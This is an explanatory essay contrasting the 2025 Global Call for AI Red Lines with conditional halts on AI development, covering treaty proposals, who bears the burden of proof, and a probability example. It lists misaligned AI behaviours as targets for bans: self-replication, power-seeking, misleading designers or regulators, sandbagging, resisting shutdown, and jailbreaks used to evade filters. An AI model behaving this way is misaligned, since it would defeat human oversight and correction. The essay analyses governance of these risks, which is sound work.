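# The Global Call for AI Red Lines as an alternative to halting until safety is proven

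## What does the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask for?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an open letter of 22 September 2025 in which scientists, former heads of state and civil society groups urge governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a specific AI use or behaviour that governments would agree to forbid under any circumstances, much as the Biological Weapons Convention forbids germ weapons no matter who holds them. Other AI development could continue under such an agreement.

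The proposal would let AI development continue, unlike a conditional halt, which would stop some class of AI development until developers met a stated condition, usually by showing that their systems are safe. Such a halt would mainly affect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Red lines can also cover much simpler software if someone uses it for a forbidden purpose.

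### The launch and the signatories

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won a Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced the Call in New York at the General Assembly's meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. She spoke as a guest, listed in the programme among the "eminent speakers" who were to reflect on the UN's role. The Assembly did not adopt the Call or vote on it.

Three organisations ran the campaign with help from 20 partners, according to its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that advises on policy and does technical research; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CeSIA and The Future Society now manage the campaign.

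At the launch, the organisers counted more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, including 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026, their website listed more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The 10 and the 15 are not directly comparable because the first count excluded the Turing Award. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work on neural networks made current AI possible. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Several senior Chinese scientists signed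 too, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

People from the leading American AI companies signed as individuals. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed by the launch, and the mid-2026 list also includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The chief executives of the three companies did not sign, as the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The companies themselves did not sign either, though Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large AI models, did. An employee's signature does not commit the employer, and the agreement would have to bind the employers.

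### The text of the letter

The letter is under 200 words long. Its signatories grant that AI could do much for human wellbeing, but they warn of engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (including children), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment, and systematic human rights violations. They add that some advanced systems have already shown deceptive and harmful behaviour, yet these systems are getting more freedom to act. Many experts expect "meaningful human control" to become harder to exert in the coming years.

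Red lines suit some items on this list better than others. A ban on helping people make pathogens directly addresses the risk of engineered pandemics. Mass unemployment could result from lawful sales of software that works as instructed, and none of the campaign's published examples of red lines addresses it.

Signing did not require agreement with every premise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, explained his signature in *AI red lines* on the day of the launch. He could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the letter's warning that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and his view of what current models do differed from the letter's. He signed anyway because "we have let too much slide".

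The organisers hesitated over the word "extinction" at first, then deliberately left it out of the letter. They told disappointed supporters that it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and that they wanted the broadest coalition they could get. They wrote about losing human control instead. They believed that loss of control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and feedback from early signatories had persuaded them that policymakers find it the more concrete idea. The word does appear in a companion article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published the same day on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. According to the article, humanity should not have to accept "a substantial risk of extinction" simply because developers do not fully understand their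 technology.

The Call asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines. Verifiable means that the parties to an agreement can check that the others are keeping it, as they do by inspecting chemical plants. The signatories also want the lines to build on existing international frameworks and AI companies' voluntary commitments, so that every provider of advanced AI is accountable to "shared thresholds".

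In this field, a threshold is a level at which a duty begins or a risk stops being acceptable. A capability threshold is a measurable level of ability at which a system counts as dangerous, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A risk threshold is a probability or size of harm above which a risk counts as unacceptable. To find out where an AI system stands relative to these thresholds, developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are tests of what the system can do or tends to do.

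At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, AI companies had already pledged to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", but each company chooses its own. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to halt further development of a model above a critical level of cyberattack ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The Call's organisers object that a competitor can set its thresholds too high, or set none, which puts more careful firms at a disadvantage. They therefore want to stop leaving the choice to individual companies.

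### Uses, behaviours and the ten examples

The letter does not name any red lines. Those appear in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, with a note that the answers may not capture every signatory's views. In the FAQ, the organisers define red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that states agree are too dangerous to permit at all. They distinguish use prohibitions, which restrict what people and organisations may do with AI, from behaviour prohibitions, which restrict what an AI system itself may do or be able to do. The World Economic Forum (2025) had made the same distinction six months before the launch.

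The companion article lists surveillance under both use prohibitions and behaviour prohibitions. A use prohibition binds whoever operates the system, at the moment of use. A police force may own software that could track everyone who crosses a public square, and it breaks the rule only if it uses the software that way. A behaviour prohibition binds the developer, who must build the system so that it refuses to do the tracking at all, before anyone uses it. The system must refuse even when the user has a legitimate purpose, such as home security, and even when the user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety filters.

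Two press reports, Armangau's (2025) *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* and The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, described the red lines as bans on uses of AI. A reader of either could easily have missed that the campaign also wants limits on how developers design the systems.

The FAQ has ten examples.

| Example | Kind | What the red line would forbid |
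|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying or using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people by their conduct) |
| Human impersonation | Use | Using or deploying systems that make users believe they are dealing with a human |
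| Children's safety | Use | Using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or for hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Deploying systems that persuade better than human experts to manipulate large populations |
| Malicious cyber use | Behaviour | Releasing, without control, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of such weapons |
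| Autonomous self-replication | Behaviour | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination principle | Behaviour | Developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control |

The campaign endorses none of these. According to the FAQ, "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" are to decide what the red lines are. Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was one of the two lead organisers, has confirmed that the organisers put the specific examples in the FAQ and kept them out of the core text. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, did name its lines. It called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging, which is an AI system's deliberate underperformance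 in a test. As Transformer pointed out, many of the same people signed both documents. The Call's organisers gave up precision for breadth, and critics soon complained that the examples sound like generic targets for regulation.

The examples also apply at different stages. Eight of the ten forbid using, deploying or releasing something. Only the red lines on self-replication and termination extend to development, the stage at which a halt would apply. None of the ten would forbid a company to build a system merely because it surpasses humans in general ability. When one reader suggested that superintelligence was the most important line to draw, the organisers answered that the red line on self-improvement is meant to catch precursors to superintelligence.

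The sorting into uses and behaviours is not very strict either. The cyber and weapons examples are listed under behaviours, but as worded they forbid a company's decision to release or deploy. The companion article is stricter, and says a behaviour prohibition requires the developer to demonstrate in advance, with high confidence, that the system will comply. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts the same burden on developers. The letter that the presidents and laureates signed has no such requirement.

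The list seems to have grown since the launch. In an early interview, CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, the data scientist Gabriel Wang went through the campaign's examples and mentioned eight, which did not include children's safety or superhuman persuasion. Both subjects came up repeatedly at the six workshops the campaign held in the following months with officials, researchers and civil society groups. The organisers report that the same six areas came up every time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. They take this as a sign of possible convergence, though a modest one, since the campaign convened the workshops itself. It is also a little odd that the six leave out mass surveillance and nuclear command,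 because the FAQ cites existing agreement between governments on both.

### From the letter to a treaty

The organisers propose that any future treaty rest on three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, robust verification that auditors can check, and an independent body that the parties to the treaty would establish to oversee its implementation.

Enforcement would work at several levels, since no single authority governs AI worldwide. A binding treaty would harmonise the rules across countries, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer one. National governments would write the rules into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, could develop standard audits and check systems from any company or country.

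The signatories are not entirely clear about how much of this they want by the end of 2026. In the letter, they ask for an agreement by then, with the red lines already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The FAQ sets out a slower timetable, in which by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement to launch talks on a binding treaty. The deadline would then mark the start of treaty negotiations, and enforcement would come some years later.

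The companion article describes the goal as an "international political agreement", while the letter has only "international agreement". The difference matters because, in diplomacy, a political agreement is usually not legally binding. The evidence suggests that the organisers did not drop "political" after the launch. Marcus quoted the sentence without it on launch day, the Global Call for AI Red Lines press release also has the shorter phrase, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had the same wording in February 2026 and again in July. The longer phrase may come from a draft, or it may be the companion article's own gloss. It fits the FAQ's timetable better than the letter's wording does, because governments can make a political declaration within fifteen months but hardly ever conclude a treaty with inspections in that time.

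About five weeks before the deadline, the UN secretary-general was still asking countries to set up AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). CeSIA complained that the Paris Call, a declaration that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had just signed, lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

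By then the organisers had also added a different kind of demand. In September 2026 CeSIA and The Future Society made a new appeal to governments with AI Safety Connect, which had hosted a presentation of the Call at UN headquarters a year earlier. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) recalls the end-of-2026 deadline and calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, "until it can be done safely". A limit with that condition is very close to a conditional halt. PauseAI, one of the organisations that signed the Call, campaigns to stop the development of more powerful general AI until people know how to build it safely.

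## How does a red line differ from a halt until safety is shown?

Red lines and conditional halts both prohibit something, so a single rule can look like either. One way to tell them apart is by what would lift the restriction. A conditional halt by definition has a condition for ending it, while a red line against letting AI launch nuclear weapons has none. Three proposals show how much these conditions vary.

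### What would end each halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and independent experts were to use that time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The signatories also held that, in general, powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the risks are manageable. They were less clear about what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months, but this never came up because the leading labs did not pause.

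FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, sets no dates. Its full text, given in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is a single sentence that would forbid anyone to build superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". It gives no numerical threshold for either condition. More than 50,000 people have endorsed the Statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In a poll that FLI released with it, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Many of the 64% would presumably drop their objection once scientists agreed, so meeting the first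 condition may help meet the second.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty plans and proposes a new "conditional AI safety treaty". Governments would set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in the UK and several other countries, would audit each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that its development paused. The paper gives no separate rule for ending a pause, which would presumably last until an institute accepted the model. This is by far the mildest of the three proposals, because work above the threshold continues unless an audit finds an unacceptable risk.

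### Five points of comparison

| | 2023 pause letter | Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional safety treaty | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people may do by default | Train systems up to the level of GPT-4 | Build anything short of superintelligence | Build anything, under audit above the compute threshold | Anything the list does not name |
| What triggers a stop | Training a more powerful system | Developing superintelligence | An institute's finding of unacceptable risk | The forbidden act or, in some versions, the ability to commit it |
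| How much the stop covers | All training above that level, whatever its purpose | One class of system | The model that failed its audit | One act, in any system, however simple |
| Who must prove what | Labs and outside experts must show that their protocols make systems safe | Whoever wants to build it must win over scientists and the public | The developer must convince the institute, yet a pause needs a finding against the developer | Depends on how one reads the ban |
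| How the restriction ends | After at least six months, with protocols in place | Scientific consensus and public support | Presumably when an institute accepts the model | Only if the parties change the agreement |

The default matters most when a danger is new. If a developer unexpectedly finds a harmful ability that isn't on the list, red lines allow the developer to continue, whereas a halt on the whole class of systems already covers that ability. Several of the treaty plans in the review are based on this worry, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted one of them, argue that nobody can anticipate every scenario in which AI could cause harm. The scientists who wrote the best-known list of red lines in 2024 called it non-exhaustive and promised to add to it. But because a halt covers the whole class, it also stops all the harmless systems in it.

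Red lines reach further in other respects. A small image generator that makes child sexual abuse material is far below any threshold in these proposals, so none of the three halts would cover it. Red lines also last longer. If scientists agreed that they knew how to control superintelligence, the Statement's first condition would be met, but a ban on helping terrorists to make pathogens would still apply.

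How much a halt covers depends heavily on its threshold. Most of the treaty plans that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. The lower thresholds, at which regulation begins, span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's plan to 10<sup>25</sup> in PauseAI's. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10<sup>25</sup>, as the level at which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk. A red line can define what it forbids without such a number, although regulators may want one to decide whose models to test.

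The proposed conditional treaty gives two different rules on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. Their next sentence requires a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an audit establishes neither that the model is safe nor that it is dangerous, the first rule suggests that the developer should wait, while the second lets the work continue. The treaty's drafters would have to choose between these rules, as would the drafters of a red line.

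### Two readings of a red line

Suppose an agreement forbids AI systems to copy themselves without authorisation, and a company has built a model that nobody is sure would comply. The same ban can be read in two ways. Under a "breach" reading, the company may go ahead until an authority shows that the model has crossed the line, much as motorists may drive until the police show that they were speeding. Under a "demonstration" reading, the company must first show that the model will not cross the line, as an aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before an airline carries passengers. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company may go ahead under the first reading but not under the second.

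Which reading applies depends partly on the kind of red line. In their World Economic Forum article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight colleagues expected governments to enforce use prohibitions typically by punishing violations after the fact, as they do with other limits on human conduct. For behaviour prohibitions, they expected a mixture of penalties and requirements before deployment, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent. This distinction seems sensible because a police force can hardly prove in advance that it will never misuse its cameras, while an engineer can at least try to prove something about how a machine will behave.

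The demonstration reading has its fullest backing in two statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, attended by Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award. IDAIS listed five red lines there:

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should have the ability to copy itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems as able as itself.
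- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

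Three of the scientists' five red lines forbid an ability, so a system could cross one before it had done anything. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account of the meeting, accordingly describes the statement as a call to prohibit the development of such systems. The red line on deception protects the evidence needed to enforce the others. If an authority had to prove a breach, it could not do so against a system that reliably fooled its tests. This is a fairly strong reason to require developers of the most capable systems to demonstrate compliance instead. The scientists put the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that the lines will not be crossed, and would accept rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

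Six months later, after a meeting in Venice, the group asked more of developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says frontier developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross red lines such as the five from Beijing. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a line. Models below those thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Venice signatories wanted the case to be quantitative and strong enough to convince the scientific community. They considered testing alone too coarse for this, though rigorous evaluations could have been enough under the Beijing statement.

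The Venice signatories were firmer about deployment than about training. They called for developers to be required to make a safety case before deploying a model above the thresholds, but said only that states "could require" approval of the case by independent experts before the developer trains the model further. If states adopted that option, the scheme would come close to licensing development as well as deployment.

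Russell had argued for a duty of this kind before either meeting. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that developers should have to give regulators a rigorous demonstration of safety before releasing a system, as the makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants must. But Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, acknowledged that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal test. He proposed that regulators start by requiring proofs that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information that bears on national security, or defaming real people.

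In this scheme, red lines give a safety requirement some definite content. They are also enforceable after release. If a system crossed a line, regulators would have it shut down and taken off the market, and might fine the provider. This would apply to every copy of an open-source model, which anyone can download, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator switch it off. Russell thus wanted both a demonstration before release and a penalty for a breach afterwards, and the two readings are compatible to that extent.

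Russell also meant the rules to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable, which helps explain why the list includes defamation, though nobody expects it to end civilisation. In the World Economic Forum article, he and his co-authors wrote that a good red line should be hard to comply with, requiring much more than a simple filter on a model's output. A company that learned to guarantee that its model never defames anyone would have learned something about guaranteeing the model's behaviour in general. But Russell called the conditions necessary, not sufficient, for safety, so a system could satisfy all of them and still do harm.

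### When the duty to demonstrate becomes a halt

The demonstration reading arguably amounts to a conditional halt. If developers may not proceed without a demonstration, and nobody knows how to produce one, then nobody may proceed.

The Call's own allies more or less accept the second premise. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the companion article to the Call, considers whether developers can prove that their systems will stay within a red line, and concludes that for many current systems built on large language models, "probably they cannot". One reason is that nobody can trace why such a model produces a given output. Another is that these models learn by imitating people, and people do unsafe things, so a successful analysis would probably show that the model does cross the line. A low error rate on ordinary requests would not be enough, because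 users deliberately search for jailbreaks. Developers who cannot show that their systems stay within the line would have to redesign them, however long that took.

Russell drew the same conclusion at the press briefing for the Call's launch. According to The Verge, he said companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", which a supporter of a conditional halt could also have said. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect.

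Still, the argument works only if developers cannot provide the required demonstration, and that depends on what regulators accept. Russell called for proofs in his Senate testimony, and in a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?* he said that AI systems need formal mathematical guarantees. No developer can offer such a guarantee for a large language model today, so requiring a demonstration that meets his standard would stop them. Under the Beijing wording, a regulator could accept a thorough set of evaluations, and many models would then pass. China already imposes a similar duty. According to the companion article, providers of generative AI there must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Chinese companies have released many models under that rule, evidently on evidence well short of a proof.

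Nuclear power falls between these cases. Regulators demand a very low probability of failure before a plant may operate, whether or not the applicant knows how to achieve it. Scholefield and colleagues mention an American goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers found ways to argue that their designs met such targets, and the industry built reactors. A duty to demonstrate safety therefore acts as a halt until engineers know how to meet it, after which it becomes an ordinary licensing requirement.

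The proposals also differ in which activity has to wait. Russell's Senate proposal applies before release, so a company could keep training larger models and using them in its own laboratories. The proposal would therefore do little about a system that escapes control before release. The Venice proposal's optional clause would let a state stop further training as well.

Such a halt is usually described as applying to one red line only, which limits what the developer has to prove but not what stops in the meantime. A company that fails to show that its model cannot copy itself does not also have to show that the model is good for employment or democracy, and it may proceed once it solves the copying problem. But the same general-purpose model translates contracts, writes software and answers questions about viruses. If a regulator blocks its release because of the answers about viruses, nobody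 can use it for translation or software either. Developers might avoid this by selling a narrower product, or by removing the dangerous knowledge if they can do so reliably. Small models below the early-warning thresholds would hardly be affected. The burden would fall on the most capable general-purpose models, which are the ones that advocates of a halt want to stop.

The argument therefore seems right for frontier models if the standard of proof is strict, but wrong as a general claim about red lines. It also shows why some supporters of the Call and some supporters of a halt can want nearly the same thing but describe it differently.

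Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on who should carry the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, assumes that in practice policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone intervenes. He wants tests that would persuade them, such as a hypothetical randomised trial of whether people without training can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries. Ideally, developers would prove that they understand how their systems reach conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet and that developers may have to rely on broader risk assessments instead. Righetti's position is more realistic about politics, but it means a model may be dangerous for some time before anyone has run a convincing trial.

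Russell has since also distinguished his proposal from a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies "pace the frontier", and compared this to a Formula 1 race in which a safety car makes everyone slow down without stopping. He said explicitly that training and technical progress would continue. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the exchange, Russell replied in The Guardian that slowing down to make time for safety research is the wrong way round. He compared AI to aircraft, which enter service only when they have passed their tests and the government has certified them, even if that takes more than a year. Boeing does not release a new aircraft every year and hope the tests will be finished in time. Russell objects to setting the pace first and fitting the safety work into it,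 and the six-month pause of 2023 is open to a similar objection.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Suppose that before any test, regulators believe there is a 20% chance that a new model can cross a certain red line. Their evaluation catches 60% of the models that can cross it and wrongly flags 10% of those that cannot.

Imagine 100 such models. Twenty can cross the line, and the test flags 12 of them and misses 8. Eighty cannot, and the test flags 8 of these by mistake and clears the other 72. So the test flags 20 models in all, of which 12 really are dangerous, or 60%. It gives 80 models a clean result, and 8 of those are dangerous, or 10%. The same calculation for a clean result, written with Bayes' rule, is

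P(can cross | clean) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%.

The two rules set different thresholds for the same evidence. Under the breach reading of a ban, an authority may stop a model only if there is a more than 50% chance that the model can cross the line. Under a halt, a developer may go ahead only if that chance is at most 1%.

| Test result | Models out of 100 | Of these, able to cross | Chance that a model can cross | Ban that needs more than 50% | Halt that needs at most 1% |
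|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 12 | 60% | Stop | Stop |
| Clean | 80 | 8 | 10% | Go ahead | Stop |

Both rules stop the flagged models, but only the halt also stops the ones that test clean. The ban lets 8 of the 20 dangerous models through and stops 8 harmless ones. The halt lets no dangerous model through, but it stops all 80 harmless ones. Without any test, each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so the ban would let every model go ahead and the halt would still let none. A developer under the halt would need a much better test. If the rate of false alarms stayed at 10%, the test would have to catch at least 96.4% of the dangerous models for a clean result to bring the chance of danger down to 1%. Several tests together could also achieve this, if they did not all miss the same models.

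The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If a weaker model has only a 2% chance of being able to cross the line, a clean result on the same mediocre test lowers that chance to 0.9%, and the model passes even under the halt. A flagged result raises the chance only to about 11%, so the ban would still let the model go ahead. Each side therefore has good reason to dispute the starting estimate, which no test supplies.

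A 50% rule and a 1% rule can each be justified, depending on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let H be the harm from letting a dangerous model through and C the loss from stopping a harmless one. If the model is dangerous with probability p, stopping it is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when p is greater than C / (C + H). This threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% when letting a dangerous model through is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. A ratio of 99 may well be too high for defamation and is surely too low for an engineered pandemic, so a regulator using this formula would set a different standard for each red line.

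If a red line is read as requiring a demonstration of safety, it applies the halt's 1% standard to each danger separately. A model that met this standard on each of the five Beijing lines could still have nearly a 5% chance of crossing at least one of them, if the risks were independent. A halt that required 1% for all dangers combined would be stricter and would block this model, even without counting dangers that are not on the list.

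### Mixed cases

A red line on superintelligence itself is the most important case that combines the two approaches. One example of a more aggressive red line, given by Segerie of CeSIA, is a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely. This is almost word for word the first condition of FLI's Statement, so the same rule has appeared as both a red line and a conditional halt.

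Supporters of the Statement also disagree about what to call it. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. Russell, who signed it, said in FLI's press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction. He has a point, since "you may not build it until it is safe" and "you must make it safe before you build it" are logically the same rule. But the Statement differs from aircraft certification in two ways. An aircraft maker can get its own design approved regardless of its competitors' progress, whereas a single company cannot create a broad scientific consensus by itself. The Statement also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety measure, so a superintelligence that every scientist trusted would remain forbidden if the public did not want it.

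A red line holds under any circumstances, but the Statement has exit conditions, so it is a conditional halt on a narrow class of systems. It still somewhat resembles a red line because it doesn't restrict other AI. Which systems belong to the class is somewhat uncertain because the definitions differ. The Statement's introduction, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most" of them. Developers could reach the lower standard much sooner.

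Segerie has also suggested a ban on deploying any system that a panel of experts chosen by an international institution judges to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. This is formally a red line, and few people would object to it, but it doesn't specify any act. The experts would have to assess everything the system might do, as they would under a halt. If they had to find a non-trivial probability before they could forbid deployment, the rule would work like the conditional treaty's pause. If the developer had to satisfy them that the probability was trivial, it would be a conditional halt on deployment.

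The Beijing line on self-improvement is mixed in another way. It forbids AI systems to improve themselves or build equally able successors unless humans explicitly approve and assist. The line permits nearly any programme of AI research if a company's own engineers can give the approval, but it would halt automated AI research if the approval has to come from a regulator who waits for evidence of safety. Company policies that stop development at a capability threshold until safeguards are ready raise the same question of who decides.

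Some proposals set a flat cap on training. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those in Scholefield and colleagues' review, would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with no condition for lifting the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement also limits the size of training runs. A permanent cap resembles a red line because applying it requires only a count of operations, not a judgement about safety, but like a halt it stops harmless work along with dangerous work. It also has to be lowered regularly to stay effective, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

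## Can the lines be drawn precisely enough to enforce?

To enforce a ban, an authority has to be able to tell when someone has broken it. The Call's organisers left the exact wording of the red lines to later negotiations. Soon after the launch, Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA argued online about whether any wording could be exact enough. Both favour regulating AI.

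### An argument about triggers

Habryka understood a red line as a clearly identifiable threshold that triggers drastic regulatory action when crossed. He thought almost none of the campaign's examples met that standard. He pointed out that people already use AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans, and that models get steadily better at self-replication tests, with no natural point at which to say that a model can now self-replicate.

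He made up three red lines to show how little the format rules out. They would forbid AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population, systems that communicate anything inaccurate or serve as propaganda, and systems whose development takes water from communities that are short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies with no clear trigger and assumed the organisers would oppose them too, but he could find nothing in the campaign's definition that excluded them. He concluded that the organisers wanted a fairly narrow set of policies but had not made clear which. He thought signatories who had imagined very different policies might therefore come into conflict later.

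Segerie conceded that red lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area, but he denied that this makes them unworkable. Where there is no natural threshold, he argued, governments can agree on one, as regulators did with numerical risk targets for aircraft and nuclear plants. He did not much care whether such a threshold was ten times higher or lower, as long as there was one. The treaty could leave the technical definition to a technical body, which would update it as the science advances. The EU already does something similar, with duties set out in the AI Act and details in a code of practice. Segerie also argued against waiting for a natural threshold, because AI may improve so gradually that no moment ever looks like the obvious one to stop.

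He is right that a line can be arbitrary and still work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop held by the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute, compares AI thresholds to the number of hot days that define a heatwave. A weather service can issue warnings based on that number even though the choice is partly arbitrary. Similarly, a speed limit of 50 km/h can be enforced even though 49 would have worked as well.

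But people already know how to measure temperature and speed. There is no agreed scale for an AI's ability to replicate or to help with a weapon, so a technical body told to set a limit would first have to invent the scale. This part of Habryka's objection still holds. Deciding what to measure is harder than deciding where to put the limit. Leaving the decision to a technical body also means that governments would sign before they knew exactly what they had banned.

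His invented red lines are a weaker objection, because a campaign can have good reasons for choosing some bans over others even if its one-sentence definition doesn't state those reasons.

### Three criteria for a good red line

Russell and his World Economic Forum co-authors had already proposed such reasons. Ideally, they wrote, a red line has three properties:

- **Clarity:** the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
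- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation does severe harm and plainly offends against what society accepts.
- **Universality:** the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

Habryka's invented examples fail these tests. People disagree about whether automation that displaces workers is wrong. A ban on inaccuracy would cover errors that do no severe harm, such as a chatbot getting a recipe wrong, and whether a data centre takes too much water depends on the local supply. But several serious proposals fail as well, as Russell and his co-authors admitted of their own list. It includes defamation, whose legal definition varies by jurisdiction, and discrimination, although countries disagree about which groups to protect.

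The criteria give mixed results for the campaign's examples too.

| Example | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | High for launch authority, lower for other "critical" decisions | High | High |
| Undisclosed impersonation | High | Depends on the case | Doubtful |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Low | High | High |

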